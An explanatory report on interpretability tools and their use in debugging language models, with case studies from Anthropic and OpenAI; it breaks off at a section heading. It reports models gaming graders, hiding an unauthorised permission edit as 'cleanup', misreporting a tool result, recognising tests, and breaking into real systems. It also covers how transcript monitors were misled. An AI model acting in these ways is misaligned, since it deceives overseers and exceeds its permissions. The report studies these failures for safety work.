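# Interpretability tools for debugging models at AI laboratories and startups

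## The tools and the stages of building a model

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal activity to explain its behaviour. A neural network computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training procedure rather than written by a programmer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. So when a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, behaves oddly, its developer has no faulty line of code to look for.

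Several groups, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind and startups such as Goodfire, have built tools that could fill that gap. It is hard to establish how much developers use these tools for debugging, even though it looks like an obvious use. The answer depends partly on what kind of fault the developer faces and what each tool can do about it.

All the tools work on activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. These numbers hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

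### How developers build a model, and what goes wrong

Building a model starts with preparing data. The developer collects text, filters out junk and duplicates, and assembles smaller sets of worked examples for the model to imitate later. A typical fault is a prompt paired with a response that doesn't match it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training examples for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

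In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model at one point in training) along the way. The typical fault is a loss spike, in which the loss, a measure of prediction error, jumps when it should be gradually falling. The developer then has to decide whether to wait, go back to a checkpoint or change the settings.

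Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model imitates worked examples, learns from preference data (pairs of responses marked preferred and rejected), and attempts tasks that an automated grader scores. The model can learn to score well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions ruled out macros, but the model used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script.

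Evaluation comes next, and its characteristic problem is that the model can recognise a test as a test, so good behaviour in it may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition inside Claude on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding actions where the model never mentioned the possibility in writing. The figure was under 1% on real conversations from users who had opted in to training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using these rates to compare settings, because the method does not measure the true frequency of recognition.

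After deployment, users bring inputs that nobody tried beforehand, and the faults they find are ordinary product failures. Anthropic caught a fault of this kind before releasing Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the output of a software tool. When auditors gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, it reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

A fault often shows up later than the stage that caused it. The mismatched translations were a mistake in the data, but people saw the problem when a half-trained model answered English questions in Russian.

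### Debugging and monitoring

Debugging a model takes four steps: noticing a fault, locating it, finding its cause and testing a fix. An example from Anthropic illustrates the first three. Staff noticed that early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. To locate the fault, they looked at five transcripts and found internal references to the foreign language well before the model produced any of it. This suggested that mismatched training pairs were the cause, and when they searched the data they found examples that fit. Testing a fix would mean removing those examples, retraining and counting the foreign-language replies again, but the published account ends with the discovery of the examples.

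The cause of a fault can also lie outside the network. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment at an outside company, and attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two problems in the models' conduct. Studying the models' activations may help explain their conduct, but it could not have revealed the misconfiguration.

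Monitoring differs from debugging in that a monitor continuously checks a model for a known kind of fault but does not necessarily explain it. If a monitor flags a thousand transcripts for reward hacking, the developer knows that the problem exists and where to look, but not which grader or examples taught the model to do it. A monitor can therefore help a developer notice a fault and sometimes locate it. It is easy to mistake evidence that a company uses interpretability tools for monitoring for evidence that it debugs with them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring and finding root causes as separate lines of work for Anthropic's interpretability team.

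Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, are an easier alternative to every interpretability tool. An engineer reads what the model wrote, changes the prompt and tries again. The team used one of these methods in the Russian case too. The prompt mentioned vodka, so they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when what it wrote leaves something out. Lindsey expects this to happen more often, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

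### Probes

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field by its starting point. Some researchers choose a concept and look for it in the network; others break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. The probe belongs to the concept-first approach. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, and its usual form is a single line:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

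Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned offset. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, and a probe for reward hacking has weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and offset b = −0.5. For a token with activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding the offset gives 1.0, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.73. For a second token with h = (−1, 1, 0.5), the weighted sum is −2, the offset lowers it to −2.5, and the score is 0.08. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the first token raises an alarm.

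A probe takes so little computation that it can run on everything a model produces. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents such probes as real-time detectors, and some large laboratories run probes in production. Training a probe is harder, because it requires clear examples with and without the property. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a probe picks up correlations, which need not be causes. If all the cheating examples come from coding tasks and all the honest ones from essays, the probe may detect code instead of cheating. Because they need examples, developers also can't train a probe for a fault they haven't thought of.

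### Sparse autoencoders and feature browsers

To find concepts that nobody specified in advance, researchers need to take the activations apart. Single neurons make poor units, because each one responds to many unrelated things, probably because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. A feature is a pattern of activations that tracks one recognisable concept. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write this kind of network as two equations, which for an SAE come to:

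z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations h by a large table of weights, adds an offset, and applies a function f whose output is never negative. The result, z, is the sparse code. It has one entry per feature and is often 32 or more times as long as h. At 32 times, a model with 4,096 activations per token has about 131,000 features, nearly all of them zero on any given token. The bottom line is the decoder, which uses the few nonzero features to rebuild an approximation ĥ of the original activations. Training brings the approximation closer to the original while keeping the number of active features small.

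Features have no labels at first. To find out what a feature tracks, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A feature browser displays those passages, along with the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Hanna and colleagues show a feature from Google's small open model Gemma 2 that activates at the end of plural subjects, such as "The keys on the cabinet". A person or another language model then writes a label, but researchers have not settled how to check whether a label is right.

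Someone with a bad transcript can open the browser, see which features were active and compare them with those in a good transcript. This helps to locate a fault and may suggest a cause. The weakness is that the SAE may never have learned a feature for the relevant concept, in which case the browser won't show it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. It is meant to show how the model got from the prompt to the answer, which a list of active features does not explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which replaces processing steps inside the model with transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a step's output instead of rebuilding its input. The result is a substitute model made of features.

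Each node in the graph is an active feature, a prompt token, a candidate output token or an error term for what the transcoders failed to reproduce. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another and equals the source's activation times the strength of the connection. If a source feature has activation 4 and the connection has strength 0.5, the edge is 2. A feature that receives edges of 2, 1 and −0.5 has a total input of 2.5, and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

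In one worked example, a small research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG".

Even after the software removes the weakest nodes and edges, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The method also holds the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens to draw on) fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no visible influence, and the researchers suspect that its real contribution comes through attention. Knowledge Atlas, a third-party summary of the method, says that only about a quarter of prompts produce a satisfying graph.

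A deeper problem is that the graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer as the original by a different mechanism. Without error correction, the largest substitute for the small research model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. The researchers correct the errors on each prompt they study so that the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. They therefore change features in the original model and check whether the downstream effects match the graph's predictions. The effects mostly match, with some deviations.

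People outside the laboratories can also try these methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Users can annotate and share the graphs, and change feature values to test a hypothesis. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library in the company's fellowship programme. A partner organisation, Decode Research, added it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can produce graphs without writing code. The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters (weights) on a single graphics processor, while earlier open tools handled up to 2 billion. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since written their own versions of the method. The library does not give the public access to Claude's internals, so work done with it is evidence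 about open models and only indirect evidence about practice at the large laboratories.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. One common way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Anthropic's auditors made a direction for test awareness this way, using matched prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. Another option is to use the direction that an SAE feature adds to the activations.

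In debugging, steering is mainly a way to test a suspected cause. If a feature drives the fault, weakening the feature should reduce the fault, and steering in a random direction of the same size should have much less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran that comparison in a toy setting where the instructions rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Steering the activations from "reward" towards "penalty" made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The same team's attempt to steer a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time, and some of the verses came out strange. Steering can also serve as a temporary fix, though it doesn't correct the bad data or the faulty grader.

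### Natural-language readouts

The newest of the tools, the natural-language readout, translates activations into written descriptions. The version from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One writes a short text about an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The activation is easier to rebuild from a text that captures more of its content, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on.

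Having a language model describe a model's activations in words is useful when nobody has a theory yet. An engineer can read the descriptions along a transcript and notice that "Russian" keeps turning up, without having thought to ask about it. But the descriptions contain invented details, such as quotations that are not in the text or the name of a king where the passage mentions only the dynasty. An engineer can check these details against the transcript, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, and a language model that writes descriptions has more room to make things up than a probe does. The researchers read the descriptions for themes, trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens, and confirm it by other means.

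The Jacobian lens, a lighter related tool, uses a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts at a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* and have released the code.

### Cost and access

The table gives the computing time needed to build the tools in H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimates for attribution graphs come from Ameisen and colleagues. The figure for readouts is calculated from the training time that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, and it leaves out a preparatory stage.

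| Tool | What it takes to build | Access it needs | Debugging step it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples and very little computing | Activations at one layer | Noticing a known fault; locating it |
| SAE and feature browser | A second network for each layer studied, plus labels for its features | Activations over a large body of text | Locating; suggesting a cause |
| Attribution graph | Transcoders for the whole model: about 210 H100-hours at 2 billion parameters, 3,844 at 9 billion | The full weights | Finding the cause of one particular output |
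| Steering | A direction, often from two contrasting prompts | The ability to change activations while the model runs | Testing a cause; sometimes a temporary fix |
| Natural-language readout | About 576 H100-hours at 27 billion parameters | The weights, and activations at one layer | Suggesting a cause |

On a server with eight chips, 210 hours of chip time takes a little over a day and 3,844 hours takes about 20 days. Any large laboratory can afford that, but it is a real expense for a small company with one model to debug, unless somebody has already published transcoders for the model it uses.

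The compute needed to run a tool matters as much. A readout produces around 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. The paper describes that as roughly the practical limit and rules out readouts for every token of a training run, though it suggests SAEs or probes might be practical at that scale.

All five tools need access to the model's internals. A business that rents a closed model over the internet normally gets only text back, so it cannot use the tools on that model. The tools are available to developers, companies that run open-weight models, and outsiders given special access by a developer.

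### Grading the evidence of use

Claims that somebody "uses" interpretability cover very different things. Four levels keep them apart:

- Published experiment: researchers tried the tool on a model, often one with a planted fault, and wrote up the result. The toy test with odd and even numbers is an example.
- Single investigation: a developer used the tool on a real fault in a model it was building. The Russian replies belong here.
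- Standing practice: the tool is part of a routine that the developer repeats from model to model, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- Paid product: a customer outside the company pays for the tool or for work done with it. Goodfire's platform Silico, for instance, has a public pricing page.

The levels are not strictly ordered. A sale shows that somebody expected the tool to be useful, but the buyer may hardly use it, and engineers may rely every day on a tool that is never for sale. A price list alone does not show that anyone has bought the tool.

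Most of the evidence at every level comes from companies with an interest in how it looks. Anthropic, for example, built the readouts and reported their success on its own model. A team that spends two weeks with a feature browser, learns nothing and then finds the bug by reading the data has little reason to publish that. The public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often the tools succeed, because outsiders do not know how many attempts failed. They also show only the minimum amount of use, since laboratories keep much of their training process confidential and a tool in daily use may leave no public trace.

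Labs do publish some negative and minor results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic has continued to develop SAEs, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still describes them as valuable and introduces a new variant. That series exists partly to share minor findings that the team is unlikely to turn into papers.

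Official disclosures help less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its models in internal use, but monitoring is a different task from debugging. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories, and promises to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The three measurements it offers the public cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. None of them measures how often engineers use tools such as feature browsers to debug models.

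## Failures that developers traced by looking inside their models

There are no public figures on how much developers use these tools, so the best evidence comes from cases in which a developer has described what it found inside its own model. Anthropic published most of these, largely in system cards, the documents in which it reports its tests of a new model, and OpenAI published the rest. People usually noticed the fault first, from what the model wrote or did, and examined its activations afterwards. For each case, it therefore matters whether the activations led them to something they could not have found about as easily from the model's behavior.

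### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an attempt to find out how much the good behaviour depended on this recognition, and whether the model sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had.

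The investigators first looked for what had changed during post-training. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about as well on other checkpoints. Then they ran an early checkpoint and the final model on the same texts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown. On the tests of misbehaviour, several features for fake or fictional material ranked in the top ten. One that the team labelled "fake or suspicious content" came first on the 100 scenarios and on a separate set about sabotaging research. Another responded to machine-generated text, and a third to writing about AI safety.

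This ranking is more convincing because the team measured the features only on the prompts of the 100 scenarios, so the growth could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests. The features also hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

A feature can grow without affecting behaviour, so the team used steering as a causal test. It collected 14 directions: four of the features that had grown, six other features with themes such as fantasy or living in a simulation, and four from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the directions tested made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, and suppressing some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the scenarios. Steering with ten random features of the same strength reduced the mentions by less and produced no misbehaviour.

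In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. It normally refused and wrote nothing about being tested. When the team suppressed an internal direction associated with being tested, the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

The effect varied a lot between sets of tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts, but stayed at zero on a set about financial crimes. An earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some directions suppressed it did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4. The final model never did worse than Sonnet 4, even in the least favourable condition. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement over earlier models, but not all of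 it. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a Transformer news article on the findings, also stresses that they do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

The steering results have other possible explanations. Suppressing a direction may damage the model's reasoning, and in the file-deletion example the model stopped reasoning about the deletion in writing. A direction might also mix the idea of a test with the idea of ethical conduct. The investigators chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect that left the text coherent. The random features are evidence against the simplest of these explanations, because they show that a push of that size is not enough to cause misbehaviour. But in 1,000 unsteered samples from the earlier checkpoint, the test-recognition features only modestly distinguished the responses in which the model mentioned a test,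 so they probably capture part of the model's recognition that it is being tested.

Black-box methods would have found the problem, and in fact they did. The model wrote about tests in plain English, and Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates. Anthropic also used a technique that compares only the outputs of two models. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the technique exaggerates the difference between the old and new scores:

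amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, its amplified score at α = 1 is 4. Sampling from these scores made the model mention tests more often and earlier in the transcript, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggested that the model recognized tests even when it did not write that down. The method did not require examining activations.

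The internal methods added an estimate of how the model would behave if it were less suspicious. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praises the work for this reason, but says the useful part was subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts, with no ambitious reverse engineering. That undersells the SAE a little, because in a further experiment with longer automated audits, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the SAE had found one of them, the "fake or suspicious content" feature. This fits Nanda's own experience at Google DeepMind, where SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods beat them once the team knew which concept it wanted.

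Anthropic did not report retraining Sonnet 4.5 as a result. The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, which requires no access to activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic for Opus 4.6, signs of test recognition in the readouts fell or stayed level on all of them. Anthropic has since worked on the realism of Petri, its automated auditing tool, and released an improved version in January 2026 and a study of coding audits in March. The Sonnet 4.5 findings may have encouraged that work, but the model's written remarks about being tested would have encouraged it too. Anthropic held back full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because that model also kept writing that it was in a test.

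### Wrong-language replies and other faults in Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried several interpretability tools in its alignment assessment, the part of pre-release testing that looks for unwanted behaviour. They included attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In the finding closest to ordinary debugging, Anthropic used natural-language readouts of the model's activations to trace replies in the wrong language to mistranslated training examples.

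Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the readouts mentioned each language, to check that the mentions were not random. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. In the Russian transcript, "Russian" appeared before the word "vodka" or any other plausible clue.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very little evidence. The mismatched pairs would explain this, because working out a prompt's original language helped the model during training.

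Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how many faulty examples there were. Without a comparison between models trained with and without those examples, the cause is very plausible but not confirmed.

An engineer could probably have found the same examples without looking inside the model. A simple program can identify the language of each prompt and response and list the pairs that differ. Someone who has just seen a Russian answer to an English question might well try this first. The list would also include legitimate pairs, such as requests for a translation, and here the readouts would help the engineer know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question to an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations, would have led them to the same observation. This is a good argument for using readouts rather than activation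 oracles, but it doesn't show that readouts work better than searching the data.

The team also used readouts to study the case in which Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator. Automated behavioural tests had already exposed the fault, but it was unclear whether the model was being deceptive. The readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the wrong report, which the researchers took to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

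An attribution graph supported the main part of this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model processed the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output. The graph estimates causal effects on the answer, but the researchers do not report suppressing either feature to see whether the answer changed. Varying the sums would be a reasonable black-box test. If the model gave the tool's answer whenever a sum was too hard to do without the tool, that would support the same explanation but provide less evidence about deception.

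In a third fault, which staff called "answer thrashing", the model kept calculating the correct answer, say 24, but repeatedly wrote down a wrong one, such as 48. Staff who knew the training data already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers, and they used the readouts to investigate.

All three investigations relied to some extent on readouts, which can be fluent but wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A readout that started with implausible descriptions instead of plausible ones learned to rebuild activations almost as accurately as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its statements after training were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The language-switching case is better supported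 than most because the researchers later found the training examples, which anyone at the company could read.

### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used evidence from inside Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations, to find faults as well as to explain them. *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the model's system card, describes an automated process that sampled transcripts during post-training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception or distress reached the top 1% of their usual range. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

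*White-Box Interpretability* reports that a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model proposed emptying some files as a way around deleting them. In another episode, an early version of the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission to make an edit, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, and that a readout described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

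In these episodes, the misconduct was visible in the transcript. A person or another language model could read the list of actions and see that the model had inserted code and then removed it. The internal evidence mattered for judging intent, because the model had given an innocent explanation in a comment. But judging intent did not always require internal evidence. In an exploit involving a file-monitoring setting, features for backdoors and malware were active, but the model had also called its own trick "sneaky" in writing.

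Anthropic's work on destructive actions is harder to replace with black-box methods. The investigators built directions for emotions by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt them. In the five actions before a destructive step, the directions for positive emotions became more active, while those for negative emotions and a direction for rigour became less active. Steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, and steering it towards negative emotions made them less frequent. A tester could look for this effect by writing cheerful and anxious prompts, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

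The investigators also found that moderate steering towards features for wrongdoing encouraged the bad action, but strong steering made the model refuse, apparently because the features' negative associations became dominant. This complicates attempts to fix a model by steering it, and means that testing a suspected cause with stronger steering can reverse the result.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was trying to fool its grader in the script with the "No_macro_used" variable comes from readouts that described the variable as a trick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for similar reasoning in Opus 4.6 with their odd-and-even-number experiment. The result was fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the effect apparently did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is a reasonable demonstration that a readout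 can detect hidden reasoning about rewards, but there is no direct causal test on the transcript that raised the concern.

Many of these findings concern earlier versions of Mythos Preview and may not represent the finished model. The summary of the system card does not mention any training task or dataset that Anthropic changed because of what a feature showed.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

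In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported evidence from inside the model that it was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless actions. Whether models have this awareness became a more pressing question after Mythos 5 and other Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, one more than it had disclosed in July.

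In July, the company had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. By September, it considered this explanation too generous and attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. It also said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

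Most of the evidence for the new explanation came from black-box methods, although the case seemed well suited to interpretability because the written reasoning was under suspicion. The investigators read the transcripts, interrupted them with questions, and edited them to see how the model would continue. They also showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. Editing the transcript to make the environment look more real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did, unless the new evidence was unambiguous.

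The internal methods played a supporting role. The investigators used readouts and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and the readouts for 44 of them (19%) contained signs that the environment was real. With the template lens, the investigators found words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

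Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of hidden doubts. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than the readouts because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence, even though the written reasoning had already misled the company once in this case.

A black-box method clearly failed in one case. An automated monitor that read the transcripts afterward flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. The investigators tried a remedy that was also black-box. When they removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, the results and the user's messages, it flagged about half of the actions.

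Anthropic then searched its training process for the cause of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single cause. Mild forms of the behaviour appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the behaviour on a separate test. The company hypothesises that such changes explain why its newer models do better, but says it does not fully understand the root cause or why Mythos 5 was so badly affected. It used language models to grade transcripts for most of this work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents for itself.

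### Persona features and latent attribution at OpenAI

In OpenAI's best-known cases, its researchers created the fault on purpose. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong health advice or insecure code, may start behaving badly in unrelated conversations too. This matters to developers because a small batch of poor data could cause faults that nobody would think to check for.

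The researchers used an SAE to compare a model before and after the bad training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the SAE as based on GPT-4o, then a widely used model, with about two million features, which OpenAI calls latents. The researchers selected the features whose activation had grown the most and steered the model with each in turn, while another language model graded the results. Several of the features corresponded to personas. One, for a "toxic persona", was active in every model with emergent misalignment that the team examined. Steering towards it produced misalignment, and steering away reduced it. In a follow-up, the team found that some of the features that had weakened corresponded to a helpful assistant, and that these also had a causal effect on good behaviour.

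This suggests an intuitive explanation: narrow training can have broad effects because it strengthens a character the model could already represent. OpenAI notes that reading current models' written reasoning also helps in understanding them, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and written reasoning may become less informative in future.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a debugging method. It requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without, and the features that change the most may have nothing to do with it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address both problems with a method that needs only the faulty model. They give it the same prompt many times and collect pairs of responses, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one not. For each feature, they then estimate how much it contributed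 to each response:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the list of activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many other prompts, and d is the direction of the feature. The gradient, g, describes how the model's prediction error on the response would change if the activations changed slightly. The first bracket measures whether raising the feature makes the response more or less likely, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level.

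Suppose a feature is 2 units above average, and g · d is −0.3 for a bad response. Then δ is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average would make the bad response less likely, raising the error by about 0.6. For a good response to the same prompt, the feature is still 2 units above average, but g · d might be −0.1, so δ is only 0.2. The difference of 0.4 suggests that the feature favours the bad response. The researchers average these differences over tokens and pairs and keep the 100 features with the largest averages.

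The formula is an approximation, and it works poorly when the gradient changes a lot between the two levels of the feature. But it is faster than removing the two million features one by one, which would require a separate run of the model for each. The short list is checked by steering, which is slower but more direct.

The new method was tested on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The tests used 35 pairs of responses for the first model and 148 for the second. In both cases, the method found more features that could reduce or produce the bad behaviour than a ranking by change in activation did.

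The same feature, which the team named "provocative", ranked first on both lists. It activated most strongly on long, emotional political arguments. Steering towards it raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other listed feature. Those figures call for some caution because they come from adding the feature to a well-behaved model, which shows only that it can produce the behaviour. Suppressing features in the faulty models is a better test of what was wrong with them, and many of the top 100 also had an effect in that test.

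In the health-advice case, the researchers had trained the model on bad advice themselves, so they already knew the cause, and black-box methods could not have told them more about where the fault came from. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say where the model that endorsed users' beliefs came from, so it is unclear whether its fault arose in normal development. They also do not trace the fault to any training examples. For both models, the method identified something inside the network that drives the behaviour and that a developer could monitor or suppress, but the published work does not report any retraining.

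### What the investigations changed

The table shows where each case falls on the four-level scale: published experiment, single investigation, standing practice and paid product. The last column gives the outcome reported in the published accounts.

| Case | Model | Level | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5, released | Single investigation | An estimate of the effect on test results; no change to the model |
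| Wrong-language replies | Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, later released | Single investigation | Faulty training examples found; no repair reported |
| Ignored tool results | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single investigation | An explanation; no repair reported |
| Answer thrashing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single investigation | A suspected cause in the training data; no repair reported |
| Rule-breaking and concealment | Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, later in limited release | Single investigation, with some routine screening | Evidence about intent; no repair reported |
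| Cybersecurity incidents | Released Claude models, an early checkpoint and an internal research model | Single investigation | New tests and monitors, which did not depend on the internal evidence |
| Persona features | Models altered for research | Published experiment | Features that control the behaviour |
| Inaccurate health advice | A model altered for research | Published experiment | Features that control the behaviour |
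| Endorsing users' beliefs | Origin not stated | Published experiment | Features that control the behaviour |

Six of the nine cases involve models that Anthropic was developing or had released, so the company has used these tools on real faults. None is a paid product. The screening of Mythos Preview's training transcripts is the closest to routine practice, since Anthropic ran it repeatedly without waiting for someone to report a problem, but one model is not enough evidence that the company does this for every new one.

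No developer reports changing a dataset, a training run or a product because of evidence from inside a model. Anthropic did make changes after the cybersecurity incidents, including adding pre-release tests and isolating its test environments, but the transcripts and the misconfigured network were reason enough for those. At least one developer has probably made a change based on internal evidence without reporting it. Anthropic had good reason to delete the mismatched translations, for example, and system cards describe how a model behaves without listing every correction to its training data. In a case like that, a company could easily show the value of these tools by reporting how often the fault occurred before and after the repair.

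## How routine the tools are inside the large laboratories

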